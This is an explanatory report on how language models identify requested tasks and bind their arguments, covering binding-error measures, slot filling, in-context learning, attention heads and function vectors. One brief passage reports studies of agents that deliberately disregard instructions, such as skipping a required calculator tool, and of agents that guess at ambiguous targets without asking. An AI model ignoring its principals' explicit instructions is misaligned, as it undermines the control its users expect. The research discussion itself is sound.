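# Task identification and argument binding in language model instruction following

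## What it means to identify a task and to bind its arguments

Instruction following is what a language model does when it carries out a request written in ordinary language. Most requests name something to do and several particulars of how, to what or for whom. A model can get the first part right and a particular wrong. Take this request:

> Translate the second paragraph into Portuguese, keep it under 80 words, and send it to Alex Chen in Legal.

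The request calls for two operations, translating and sending. *Task identification* means working out that the user wants these operations and not others, such as summarising or filing. The operations need four particulars, known as *arguments*: a target, a language, a constraint and a recipient. *Argument binding* means giving each argument the right value. A model makes a *binding error* when it identifies the task correctly but gives at least one argument the wrong value. With this request, a model could misidentify the task or make a binding error.

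| Argument | Value in the request | A binding error |
|---|---|---|
| Target | the second paragraph | The model translates the third paragraph |
| Language | Portuguese | The model writes Spanish |
| Constraint | translation under 80 words | The model keeps its covering note under 80 words and lets the translation run long |
| Recipient | Alex Chen in Legal | The model writes to Alex Chen in Sales |

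In every row, the translation may be fluent and the email program will show the message as sent, so someone who checks only whether a translation was sent will find nothing wrong.

### Notation and a measure

A request can be written as a task *t* with a list of role-value pairs:

*t*(*r*₁ = *v*₁, …, *r*ₖ = *v*ₖ)

The example then becomes translate-and-send(target = second paragraph, language = Portuguese, constraint = under 80 words, recipient = Alex Chen in Legal), which combines the two operations into one compound task. Let *t*′ and *v*′ᵢ be the task and the values that the model acted on. A binding error occurs when *t*′ = *t* but *v*′ᵢ ≠ *v*ᵢ for at least one role.

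*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) defines almost the same thing for agents, meaning models that act through outside software. It describes an action as a tool, the set of entities the tool acts on (people, files, events and accounts), and any other arguments. An entity binding failure occurs when the tool matches the intended one but the entity does not. The agents tested never picked the wrong tool, but those built to act directly chose the wrong entity in about a quarter of runs. In this report, "argument" is broader than "entity" and also covers languages and word limits.

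The measure that goes with this notation is the rate of wrong arguments given the right task:

P(at least one *v*′ᵢ ≠ *v*ᵢ | *t*′ = *t*)

One can also compute it for a single role, such as the recipient. The condition after the bar separates argument binding from task identification. If a model summarises the paragraph and sends nothing, the run gives no evidence of how well the model picks recipients, so it should not count for or against the model's binding.

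Suppose a model identifies the task correctly 99% of the time and gets each of the four arguments right 97% of the time, independently. When it identifies the task correctly, it gets all four arguments right 0.97⁴ ≈ 88.5% of the time, so the conditional error rate is about 11.5%. It gets both the task and all the arguments right in 0.99 × 0.885 ≈ 87.6% of requests. Of the 12.4% that fail, one percentage point comes from wrong tasks and the rest from binding errors, which make up about 92% of all failures.

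The independence assumption favors a higher conditional rate. If the errors all fell on the same hard requests, the rate would drop to 3%, though binding errors would still be three-quarters of the failures. The rate also rises with the number of arguments. With eight independent arguments, each bound correctly 97% of the time, the conditional rate would be nearly 22%.

### Intent detection and slot filling

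Designers of voice assistants separated identifying a task from binding its arguments long before large language models. *A survey of joint intent detection and slot-filling models* (Weld, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes the semantic frame, the structure these designers used. For "find recent comedies by James Cameron", the frame has the domain *movies*, the intent *find_movie*, and slots for date, genre and director. Intent detection assigns the whole sentence to one of a fixed set of classes, and slot filling labels the words that carry the details. Researchers scored the two separately and also reported semantic frame accuracy, which counts a sentence as correct only if the intent and every slot are right.

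Much of this work used ATIS, a collection of recordings of people making flight reservations. Error rates on both subtasks had already dropped below 5% when Tur, Hakkani-Tür and Heck argued in *What's Left to Be Understood in ATIS?* that the collection was still useful. The joint score makes the remaining difficulty easier to see. *BERT for Joint Intent Classification and Slot Filling* (2019) reports a system that got 97.5% of ATIS intents right and had a slot F1 of 96.1 (F1 penalises both missed and spurious labels). It got the whole frame, meaning the intent and every slot, right only 88.2% of the time.

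A frame with the wrong intent is wrong by definition, so wrong intents account for 2.5 of the 11.8 points lost. The other 9.3 points, or 79% of the failed sentences, come from sentences with the right intent but at least one wrong slot. The conditional error rate is 9.5%, close to that in the invented example. The same subtraction for the other systems in that comparison, on ATIS and on a second set of assistant commands called Snips, shows that between 58% and 88% of failed sentences had the right intent.

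These scores measure only part of what binding now requires. As Weld and colleagues point out, "slot filling" would more accurately be called slot labelling. If a company directory lists two people named Alex Chen, a labeller only has to mark "Alex Chen" as the recipient, but an agent also has to choose one of them.

### Failures that are not binding errors

Whether an error is a *wrong task* or a binding error depends on how finely one divides tasks. If "translate into Portuguese" and "translate into Spanish" were separate tasks, the second row of the table would be a task error. In this report, an argument is anything that can change while the operation stays the same, so rescheduling the wrong meeting is a binding error, while deleting a meeting instead of rescheduling it is a wrong task.

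Some systems barely have this structure. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites benchmarks in which most robot-control models that take written instructions treated each instruction as an identifier for a known task, not as a description to interpret. In one of the paper's own comparisons, the control model π0.5 succeeded 17% of the time when objects had swapped places and the instruction stayed the same, but 1% of the time when the instruction named a different object in the same scene. Such a system may treat "pick up the cup" as the name of a memorised routine, without treating "cup" as a separate argument.

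A binding error also requires that a right value exists and that the model could have found it. Some requests have *no unique reading*. If Legal employs two people called Alex Chen and the context doesn't show which one the user means, Suresh Babu and Indukuri would class the request as truly ambiguous and consider asking the user the correct response. Sometimes even the user has not decided what they want. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) gives the constructed example of a manager who asks a colleague to look into the Henderson account, rejects the written risk analysis, asks for a client call instead, and finally settles on a short summary. No wording of the original request would have helped, because the manager had no settled intention to express.

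Agents often guess in these situations. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, wrote 69 software-operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches, and varied separately how clearly the instruction stated the action and how precisely it identified the target. They ran five combinations of model and agent software with confirmation prompts switched off. Among runs in which the agent acted, the share that did only what was intended fell from 67.9% to 8.6% as the target went from a unique name to phrases like "the old one". Making the action vaguer reduced that share much less, from 50.9% to 29.4%. When the instruction was vague, the agent's mistake was failing to ask, since the instruction did not contain the information it needed. The better evidence of misbinding comes from instructions that named the target uniquely, where the agent still touched a wrong object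 in 9.6% of the runs in which it acted.

Missing constraints are harder to notice than missing goals. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a set of newer models on 48 tasks with parts made unclear or removed. Unclear goals cut task completion by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints cut it by 2.1 points, but compliance with the intended constraints fell by 73.0 points. Agents were scored against restrictions that the instruction sometimes omitted, so the 73.0-point drop measures the effect of leaving a constraint unclear, not the rate of binding errors. The results do show that an agent can finish a task without any outward sign that a constraint is missing.

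A model can also bind the arguments correctly and still fail from *lack of ability*. It may choose the right language but write poor Portuguese, or apply an 80-word limit to the right text but miscount and write 86 words. One simple check is to give the model the subtask alone. If it also exceeds the limit when asked only to shorten a paragraph to 80 words, the problem is probably counting.

The reasoning trace, the text that some models write before they answer, can help locate a fault. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, distinguishes traces that omit or misstate a relevant instruction from traces that reach the right decision but are followed by an answer that departs from it. If a trace specifies Portuguese and the answer is in Spanish, this is still a binding error by the measure above, but the model lost the value after it wrote the correct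 one in the trace.

Lastly, a model may recognize an instruction and *deliberately disregard it*. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) discusses agents that do simple arithmetic themselves when their instructions require a calculator tool, perhaps because using the tool seems unnecessary. *AgentRx* (2026), a system for diagnosing agent failures, separates agents that fail to follow directions from agents that misread the user's goal or constraints. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) expands those categories with checks on whether the agent's goal matched the user's and whether the agent already had the information it needed. Even with these checks, it can be hard to tell disobedience from misunderstanding. A message to the wrong Alex looks the same whatever caused it, although a model has little reason to disobey an ordinary translation request.

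### Looking inside a transformer

Behaviour alone often cannot settle where a value went wrong, so researchers also examine the network. Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the vector at each position as a *residual stream*: a running total that every layer reads and adds to. Leaving out some scaling steps, one layer does this:

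new stream = old stream + attention output + feed-forward output

Because layers add their outputs to the residual stream, information that an early layer writes stays available unless a later layer cancels it. Researchers can also split this sum into the contributions of individual components.

The feed-forward part works on each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions, so a link between "Portuguese" and "translate" has to pass through attention. An *attention head* is a component that copies information from earlier positions to the current one. Elhage and colleagues show that which positions a head copies from is separable from what it copies, so a head could accurately copy a name from the wrong place. Heads can also specialise in grammar. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, describes a 2019 study of the language model BERT in which particular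 heads linked verbs to their direct objects, or prepositions to their objects, with over 75% accuracy.

*In-context learning* means doing a task from examples or instructions in the prompt, without changing the model's weights (the numbers set during training). For example, given three English words, each followed by its Portuguese translation, a model can translate a fourth. Induction heads are one mechanism that contributes to this. If the text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, the head attends to the earlier B and raises the probability that B comes next. Elhage and colleagues found such heads in small attention-only models, but only in those with at least two layers.

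Three experimental methods recur in research on tasks and arguments. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, survey all of them.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a fact from a model's internal activations, the vectors it computes while processing a text. For example, researchers could train a probe to predict the requested language from a model's activations on many translation requests. High accuracy would show that the language can be recovered from those activations, but not that the model uses it. The probe might correctly predict "Portuguese" even when the model is about to write Spanish.

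*Activation patching* gives causal evidence. The researcher runs the model on two versions of the request, one asking for Portuguese and one for Spanish, then copies a single activation from the Spanish run into the Portuguese run. If the output switches to Spanish, that activation carries information that helps determine the language. If the output doesn't change, the activation may be irrelevant, or another component may hold the same information. Testing many locations takes a lot of compute because each needs its own run. Patching can also put the network into a state that no ordinary input would produce.

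*Steering* adds a vector to a model's activations to change what it does. A common recipe averages the activations over prompts that elicit some behaviour, subtracts the average over prompts that elicit the opposite, and adds a multiple of the difference during a new run:

new activation = old activation + α × (mean₁ − mean₂)

The number α sets the strength. The method works best when the network represents the property as a separate direction. If the direction for "Portuguese" overlaps with the one for "formal letter", adding the "Portuguese" direction may change the message's tone as well as its language.

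## How a model recognises a task from examples

Users often give a model examples of a task instead of describing it. A prompt might contain eight film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", and then a ninth with no label. No instruction names the task, so the model has to infer from the examples that it should classify the ninth review and answer with one of those two words. Such prompts are also useful in experiments, because a researcher can change one part of the examples at a time and see how the answers change.

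### Random labels and latent concepts

Pairing each example input with its correct label matters less than one would expect. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) kept the example inputs and replaced each label with a random one from the same label set. They tested six language models, the largest with 175 billion parameters (adjustable weights), on up to 26 datasets. With 16 examples per prompt, random labels lowered the performance of nearly all the models by 0 to 5 percentage points. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

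Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated collection of text lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in three of four set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. So the examples did help, but mostly by showing what the inputs look like, which answers are possible and how inputs and answers alternate.

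A few months earlier, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, had proposed a theory that fits this result. In the theory, a hidden *concept* governs each document in the training data. Short biographies, for example, tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model must infer the concept behind the document, and it can make the same inference from examples. After "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. The prediction is an average over concepts:

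p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

Each further example shifts p(concept | prompt) towards the concepts that best explain the examples. If a rival concept makes each example half as likely as the true concept does, eight examples cut the rival's relative weight by a factor of 2⁸ = 256. Xie and colleagues proved that, for a simplified kind of training data, predictions become optimal as examples accumulate. The proof requires that the true concept be among those in the training data and that it differ enough from its rivals to outweigh the effect of unnatural jumps between examples, such as from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", which do not occur in real biographies.

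On this view, random labels do little harm because the reviews and the words "positive" and "negative" already indicate sentiment classification. The theory explains less when the examples show a mapping that was not in any training document.

### Task recognition and task learning

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, split in-context learning into two abilities. *Task recognition* uses the example inputs and the labels but ignores which label goes with which input:

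p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

In *task recognition*, the model identifies a familiar task from the input-output pairs in the prompt and answers from what it learned in training. In *task learning*, it uses the pairs to learn a mapping that it had not learned in training.

To separate recognition from learning, Pan and colleagues gave models three kinds of prompt. Gold prompts had correct labels, so models could use both abilities. Random prompts had random labels, so models could use only recognition. Abstract prompts had numbers, letters or symbols as labels and no description of the task, and which label stood for which class changed between test items. Knowing what "positive" means doesn't help with an abstract prompt, so success requires learning.

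They ran these prompts on 16 classification datasets with three model families, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Accuracy on random prompts stayed roughly flat regardless of model size or the number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat chance by about 10 points with eight examples. On abstract prompts, small models gained almost nothing from extra examples, while large models improved steadily. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary symbols as with the real labels.

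This narrows the result of Min and colleagues, who ran most of their experiments on models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. The performance gap between correct and random labels was wider in larger models. Pan and colleagues concede that task learning may be an advanced form of recognition in which the model maps an arbitrary symbol back to a concept it already has.

Flipped labels are a harder test, because the examples contradict what the words mean. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested models of 1 to 12 billion parameters with examples that labelled good reviews NEG and bad ones POS. It concludes that such models never override the usual meaning of a label. But the "override rate" behind this conclusion counts only answers that match both the true label and its opposite, so it has to be zero. The accuracy figures, which are more informative, show that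 with eight flipped examples Llama 3.1 8B followed the flipped meaning on 52.6% of film reviews from one dataset and the ordinary meaning on the other 47.4%. The prompt also asked for the sentiment in plain words, so the instruction conflicted with the examples.

Recognition and learning can also compete during training. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, measured both at intervals as several models trained and found that one often improved while the other got worse. Models with more of this competition tended to be worse at in-context learning at the end of training (a correlation of −0.59). Within one model family, the competition was mostly weaker in larger models.

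### Why this is not the division between task and argument

The distinction between recognition and learning is separate from the one between task identification and argument binding. Recognition and learning differ in the evidence the model uses. Recognition requires only the inputs and outputs as two separate sets, while learning also requires the pairing between them. Task identification and argument binding differ in what the model has to work out. Models identify tasks and bind arguments through both recognition and learning.

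| What the model has to work out | Are unpaired inputs and outputs enough? | Task or argument |
|---|---|---|
| English words with Portuguese words call for translation | Yes, recognition | Task |
| The output language is Portuguese | Yes, recognition | Argument |
| Pairs of numbers show addition and not multiplication | No, learning | Task |
| "foo" marks a favourable review | No, learning | Argument |

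The divisions coincide when the operation is familiar and the examples add only an arbitrary value, as in the last row. If the instruction is to classify reviews by sentiment, and the examples show that "foo" means favourable, then learning the mapping is the same as binding a label to a class. The abstract prompts of Pan and colleagues don't quite meet this condition because they contain no mention of sentiment, so the model has to infer from the pairs both what the classes are and which symbol stands for each.

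### Attention heads for recognition and learning

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the two abilities in individual attention heads. Their method uses the fact that a transformer scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of that token's output vector with the final residual stream. Because the stream is a sum that includes each head's output, one can calculate how much each head raises or lowers each label's score.

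The output vectors of the labels in the examples span a small *label subspace*. Let *a* be a head's output at the last position of the prompt, and let *P* be the projection onto the label subspace. Then:

recognition score = ‖*Pa*‖

A head scores high if it writes strongly along the directions of the label words, whether or not it favours the right one. For learning, Yang and colleagues contrast the correct label's output vector *w*\* with the vector *w*′ of each wrong label:

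learning score = average over wrong labels of *a* · (*w*\* − *w*′), divided by ‖*Pa*‖

Doubling *a* leaves this ratio unchanged, so it measures the direction of a head's output and not its strength.

For example, suppose two labels have output vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the first label is correct. A head with output (2, 2, 0) has a recognition score of about 2.8 but a learning score of 0, because it raises both labels equally. A head with output (0.5, −0.5, 3) has a recognition score of about 0.7 but a learning score of about 1.4, the highest possible with these label vectors.

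Recognition heads turn the residual stream towards the label subspace, which makes the next word likely to be a label. Learning heads then rotate the stream within that subspace towards the correct label. To check this, Yang and colleagues added the outputs of each group of heads to the residual stream at an earlier layer. The recognition heads' outputs brought the stream closer to the label subspace. The learning heads' outputs widened the gap between correct and wrong labels without bringing the stream closer to the subspace.

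They then removed the top 3% of each kind of head from Llama 3 8B, about 30 heads out of 1,024, and averaged the results over seven datasets. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy also fell sharply. Without the learning heads, that share fell by only about 10 points, but accuracy fell by about 30 because the model still answered with a label but more often chose the wrong one. When the researchers scrambled the letters of the example texts, so that the model could learn nothing from the pairs, removing the learning heads made almost no difference. When the labels were flipped, removing these heads raised accuracy, which is expected if they carry the mapping shown in the prompt.

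The recognition heads seem to respond to label words at least as much as to the task. When the researchers replaced "positive" and "negative" with 0 and 1 but kept the reviews and the way of sorting them the same, removing the recognition heads did little harm. But the heads are not tied to one pair of words, since those identified using film reviews also mattered for several other datasets with quite different labels, particularly in the Llama models.

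Recognition heads also sit in deeper layers than learning heads, which seems the wrong order if a model has to recognise a task before it can learn it. Yang and colleagues reply that their scores concern output words. The correct label becomes more likely than the wrong ones after a few layers, but labels as a group become more likely than the rest of the vocabulary only much later. "Recognition" in this sense means making the label words likely, and the model may already have identified the task in earlier layers.

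An experiment on newer models shows a similar order. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters eight examples that were all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. The models ranked "dog" above "cat" at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% after balanced examples. In one Llama model, the middle layers favoured "dog" almost every time, but the upper layers overrode it. When the labels were nonsense words from a list of five, models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and under 0.2% on "dog". Liu takes this as evidence against the theory of Xie and colleagues. But a series of nonsense labels is good evidence that the next label will also come from the list, so a Bayesian learner might well do the same.

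Some small transformers have a head that recognises the task in the fuller sense. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes models trained on sequences from a fixed set of random processes, where the task is to predict the next item of whichever process produced the sequence. One head's output came to represent the probability of each process given the sequence so far, which is the p(concept | prompt) of Xie's formula. It is unclear how far this carries over to language models, whose possible tasks do not form a short, fixed list. In language models, adding the outputs of recognition heads to a prompt without examples restored much of the lost accuracy on classification, so these outputs can at least serve as a kind of function vector.

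### Induction heads

In a prompt where every label comes after a colon, an induction head at the final colon attends to the earlier labels because they followed earlier colons. Yang and colleagues found that these heads overlap far more with recognition heads than with learning heads. On average, the top 10% of induction heads ranked at about the top 20% for recognition but only the top 50% for learning. Removing the induction heads had a similar effect to removing recognition heads. Yang and colleagues conclude that induction heads help mainly by making the label set available, and do little to select the correct label.

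Part of this overlap may come from their induction score, which adds up a head's attention to all the labels in the examples. A head that attends only to labels of the matching class can therefore get the same score as one that attends to every label equally.

The distinction matters because Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found heads that do select by class. They studied three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on prompts that label sentences with arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar". The models look up a label in three steps:

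1. At each label in the examples, about twenty middle-layer heads write in the class of the sentence before it. The position now holds a *key* (the class) and a *value* (the label).
2. At the end of the prompt, other heads work out the class of the new sentence.
3. About ninety heads in the upper layers attend to the positions whose key matches that class and copy their values.

Gao and Gao describe the attention heads in the third step as induction heads keyed on a class. These heads match a repeated category rather than a repeated token, which is what an ordinary induction head matches, so they apply the mapping shown in the examples.

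The evidence comes from activation patching. In attention, keys determine which positions are read and values determine what is copied from them, so the researchers could patch the two separately. When they swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, the values at the label positions in the upper layers of Qwen3-4B carried 86% of the effect on the answer. When they kept the labels but replaced one example's sentence with one of the opposite class, the keys carried most of the effect. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class had almost no effect. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) also found that the direct contribution of the examples was concentrated at the label positions. In that work too, breaking the pairing made three models less likely to follow the mapping, even with the same inputs and labels in the prompt.

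The lookup depends on labels being repeated. With one example per class, the models gave the right label about 20% of the time. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 80% with two examples per class, and to 96% with six. If no label has appeared twice, many of the lookup heads attend to the start of the prompt and copy nothing useful.

The models could not learn some mappings, such as labelling words by their third letter, however many examples the prompt contained. When Gao and Gao added the missing class information to the label positions by hand, accuracy on such prompts rose from 50% to 71%. The later steps could use this information once it was there, so the models failed at least partly because they had not attached a class to each label.

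### Recovering a concept part by part

A correct answer does not show that the model has worked out the rule behind the examples. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, tested this with rules whose parts they could score separately. Each input had seven or eight attributes, each of them low, medium or high. A typical rule would be "yes if x₁ is at least medium and x₅ is at most medium". To state it, a model has to name the relevant attributes and the levels allowed for each. The 48 rules took three forms: all conditions must hold, at least one must, or at least *m* must. For the last form, the model also had to recover the threshold *m*.

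The researchers told the models the form of the rule, so the models only had to work out its particulars. They also checked that the examples were enough to identify the rule. With 100 examples, only one rule fit the data in 47 of the 48 cases, and with 200 examples, only one fit in all 48.

Four open models of 24 to 72 billion parameters predicted new cases with 67% to 83% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The rules they wrote down were only 50% to 63% accurate on the same cases, and applying a model's stated rule overturned 32% to 39% of its correct predictions. The models did much better when they received the true rule, reaching 76% to 100% when it was in plain English, so difficulty in applying rules does not explain the gap.

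Most errors added something to the rule. The stated rules listed 6.6 to 7.5 attributes on average, nearly all of those available, although no true rule used more than four. When a model named a relevant attribute but got its levels wrong, it usually allowed too many. Three of the four models also almost always set the threshold too high when they got it wrong. No model ever listed exactly the right attributes. This measure is slightly too strict, since an extra attribute with all three levels allowed does not change the result when every condition must hold. But the models also almost never produced a rule that gave the same results as the true one on all inputs.

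Liu and colleagues then gave the models parts of the answer along with the examples. The table shows how often the stated rule behaved exactly like the true one, as a range across the four models.

| Form of the rule | Examples only | Plus relevant attributes | Plus attributes and levels | Same, with a false level added to each attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every condition must hold | 0–6% | 19–84% | 97–100% | 31–97% |
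| At least one must hold | 0% | 0% | 81–100% | 0–38% |
| At least *m* must hold | 0% | 0% | 0–100% | 0–16% |

For the first two forms, attributes and levels together make up the whole rule, so the high scores in the fourth column mostly show that models can copy it. The decoy test in the last column is more informative because the examples still contradicted the false levels, so a model could have removed the errors by checking the supplied rule against the examples. Scores fell in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and form, and were already zero in the twelfth.

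Models may have done better at prediction because it does not require the whole rule. A model can get many cases right from a partial rule, or by copying the label of a similar example. In *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of the task inside models. In prompts that pair countries with capitals, they could decode the word "capital" from the residual stream at the label positions. On datasets where they could decode no such word, models copied the label of a near-identical example if the prompt contained one. Liu and colleagues did not test which of these strategies their models used.

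Their models are also older. *Hero's Journey* (2026) tests rule learning in text games with newer models such as GPT-5.4-mini. Models that stated the rules better also tended to play more efficiently, but the correlation was weaker than for human players (0.54 versus 0.85). Newer models therefore still seem to have a gap between using a rule and stating it.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, asking the models to reason first, or to criticise and revise their rule, did not reliably help, but training did. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,000 rules of the "at least *m*" form and tested it on rules with new combinations of attributes. Training only on stating the rule raised full recovery from 0% to 96%, but prediction accuracy fell from 64% to chance (50%). Training on both stating rules and predicting cases raised recovery to 97% and prediction accuracy to 98%. The jointly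 trained model also recovered 94% and 98% of rules in the two forms absent from training. Joint training used three times as many examples, but the extra data alone would not explain why training only on stating rules lowered prediction accuracy. All the tests used the same artificial attributes and prompt format as the training, so they do not show whether the skill extends to rules in ordinary language.

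## Function vectors: how the recognised task is carried inside the model

When a model infers from examples that it should give antonyms, a few attention heads carry much of this information to the position where the model produces its answer. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) showed that the sum of these heads' average outputs, called a *function vector*, represents the task and can be reused in other prompts. Adding it to the residual stream can make a model give antonyms even when the prompt has no examples or instruction.

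### Extracting a function vector

Todd and colleagues began with a rough version. They averaged the residual stream of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, at the last token of many antonym prompts. When they added this average at layer 12 to a prompt containing only a new word, the model gave the word's antonym 24.3% of the time. The stream evidently contained the task, along with much else. To get a cleaner vector, they searched for the heads responsible:

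1. **Average each head's output.** Run the model on 100 prompts for task *t*, each with ten correct examples and a new query word, and keep only prompts that the model answers correctly. For each head *h*, average its output *a*ₕ at the last token:

   *ā*ₕ(*t*) = average of *a*ₕ(*p*) over the prompts *p* for task *t*

2. **Break the task.** Shuffle the labels in other prompts, so that the examples no longer show a consistent mapping. Call such a prompt *p̃*.

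3. **Patch one head at a time.** Run the model on *p̃*, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer *y* rises:

   effect of *h* = P(*y* | *p̃*, with *a*ₕ set to *ā*ₕ(*t*)) − P(*y* | *p̃*)

4. **Rank the heads.** Average each head's effect over many prompts and tasks, and keep the set *A* of heads with the largest effects. For GPT-J this was 10 heads out of 448, and for Llama 2 70B it was 100 out of 5,120.

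5. **Sum and insert.** Add up the average outputs of the chosen heads, then add the result to the stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way up the network:

   *v*ₜ = sum of *ā*ₕ(*t*) over the heads in *A*

   new stream = old stream + *v*ₜ

The heads in *A* are the same for every task. Only their average outputs differ.

For the antonym task, a correct prompt might pair "hot" with "cold" and "fast" with "slow", and end with "big". A shuffled prompt might pair "hot" with "slow" and "fast" with "cold". If the model gives "small" a probability of 5% after the shuffled prompt, and 12% once the researcher patches in one head's average, that head's effect on this prompt is 0.07. The researcher then builds one antonym vector from the ten heads with the largest average effects.

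If the researcher now gives the model the word "good" and adds the vector, "bad" becomes a likely answer. With "wet", the same vector makes "dry" likely. Since the vector is the same in both cases, the answers must differ because of the word in the prompt. That word is the operand, to which the model applies the operation supplied by the vector.

The table gives average accuracy over six tasks, including antonyms, capitals of countries and English-to-French translation.

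| Model | Shuffled examples | Same, plus vector | No examples | Same, plus vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures count only queries that the model gets right when it sees ten proper examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers. Models do much better with shuffled examples than with none, which fits Min and colleagues' finding that examples with random labels still reveal a good deal about the task.

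The vector also works in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave the antonym of x 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% with it.

### Applying an operation to any operand

The vector might be no more than a fixed offset between words. In older word embeddings, which represent each word as a single vector, adding the same offset to any country gave roughly its capital. Todd and colleagues point out that no such offset can work for antonyms, because it would have to satisfy both of these:

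big + *v* = small

small + *v* = big

Adding the two equations gives 2*v* = 0, so the offset would do nothing. Yet a single antonym vector works in both directions, so it must act by changing what later layers compute. Consistent with this, function vectors have almost no effect when added in the last layers, where little computation remains.

Other relations do work somewhat like offsets. A few months earlier, in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) traced GPT-2 Medium as it answered a question about the capital of Poland. They used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer to show which word ranks highest there. The top word was "Poland" from layer 15 to layer 18. It switched to "Warsaw" at layer 19, after that layer's feed-forward part added its output.

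Merullo and colleagues saved this output and used it in an unrelated prompt. The prompt repeated the pattern "table mug free China", and the next word should have been "China". When they replaced the outputs of the last six feed-forward layers with the saved vector, the model's top word became "Beijing". So a vector taken from a question about Poland applied the same relation to China.

The effect was real but unreliable. Across countries, the correct capital became the top word in 21.3% of cases, compared with success rates of 53.5% for a vector that capitalises words and 7.8% for one that puts verbs into the past tense. In about 37% of the country cases, the vector had no real effect, and it occasionally produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia.

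The mechanism also seems to be limited to recall. When the prompt already stated the answer, the model did not go through the two stages. Merullo and colleagues also removed 24 feed-forward layers from BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. On a task about the colours of objects, accuracy fell to 1% when the model had to produce a capitalised form that was not in the prompt, but dropped by only 17% when it could copy the word unchanged. A model can copy a recipient's name from an email request, so this mechanism probably has little to do with getting the name right.

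Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, independently arrived at a close relative of the function vector. Their *task vector*, θ(*S*), is the whole residual stream at the last token, taken from a middle layer after the model has read a set of examples *S* and a dummy query. They put it into a run on the real query *x*, where it replaces the stream at the same point instead of adding to it. The model then computes

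*f*(*x*; θ(*S*))

and the examples can influence the answer only through this one vector. Replacing the stream also erases whatever the last position had already gathered about *x*. The operand therefore has to arrive from its own position afterwards, through attention in later layers.

### What the vector contains

Todd and colleagues applied the logit lens directly to their function vectors and found that most favoured words that would be possible answers. The past-tense vector gave "received", "changed" and "killed", and the capitals vector gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". The antonym vector gave words about opposition, such as "counterpart" and "negate", while the English-to-French vector gave nonsense.

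To test whether this vocabulary is all that matters, they built new vectors that favoured the same 100 top words to the same degree. With no examples in the prompt, accuracy on antonyms fell from 48.2% with the original vector to 4.8% with the rebuilt one, and accuracy on capitals fell from 83.2% to 58.1%. Encoding the likely output words is therefore not enough to reproduce the task. Matching the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens brought antonyms back up to 39.6%, but this is a much weaker test of the idea, because so many constraints determine far more of the vector than a list of likely answers would.

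In a very small model, the vector may convey only the output space, meaning the kind of answer to give. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, added a similar vector for capitals to GPT-2 Small. The model named a capital city on all 120 test queries, but almost never the capital of the country in the prompt. When they decoded the vector, capitals that appeared in neither the examples nor the test also ranked high, so it had not just stored the answers from its examples.

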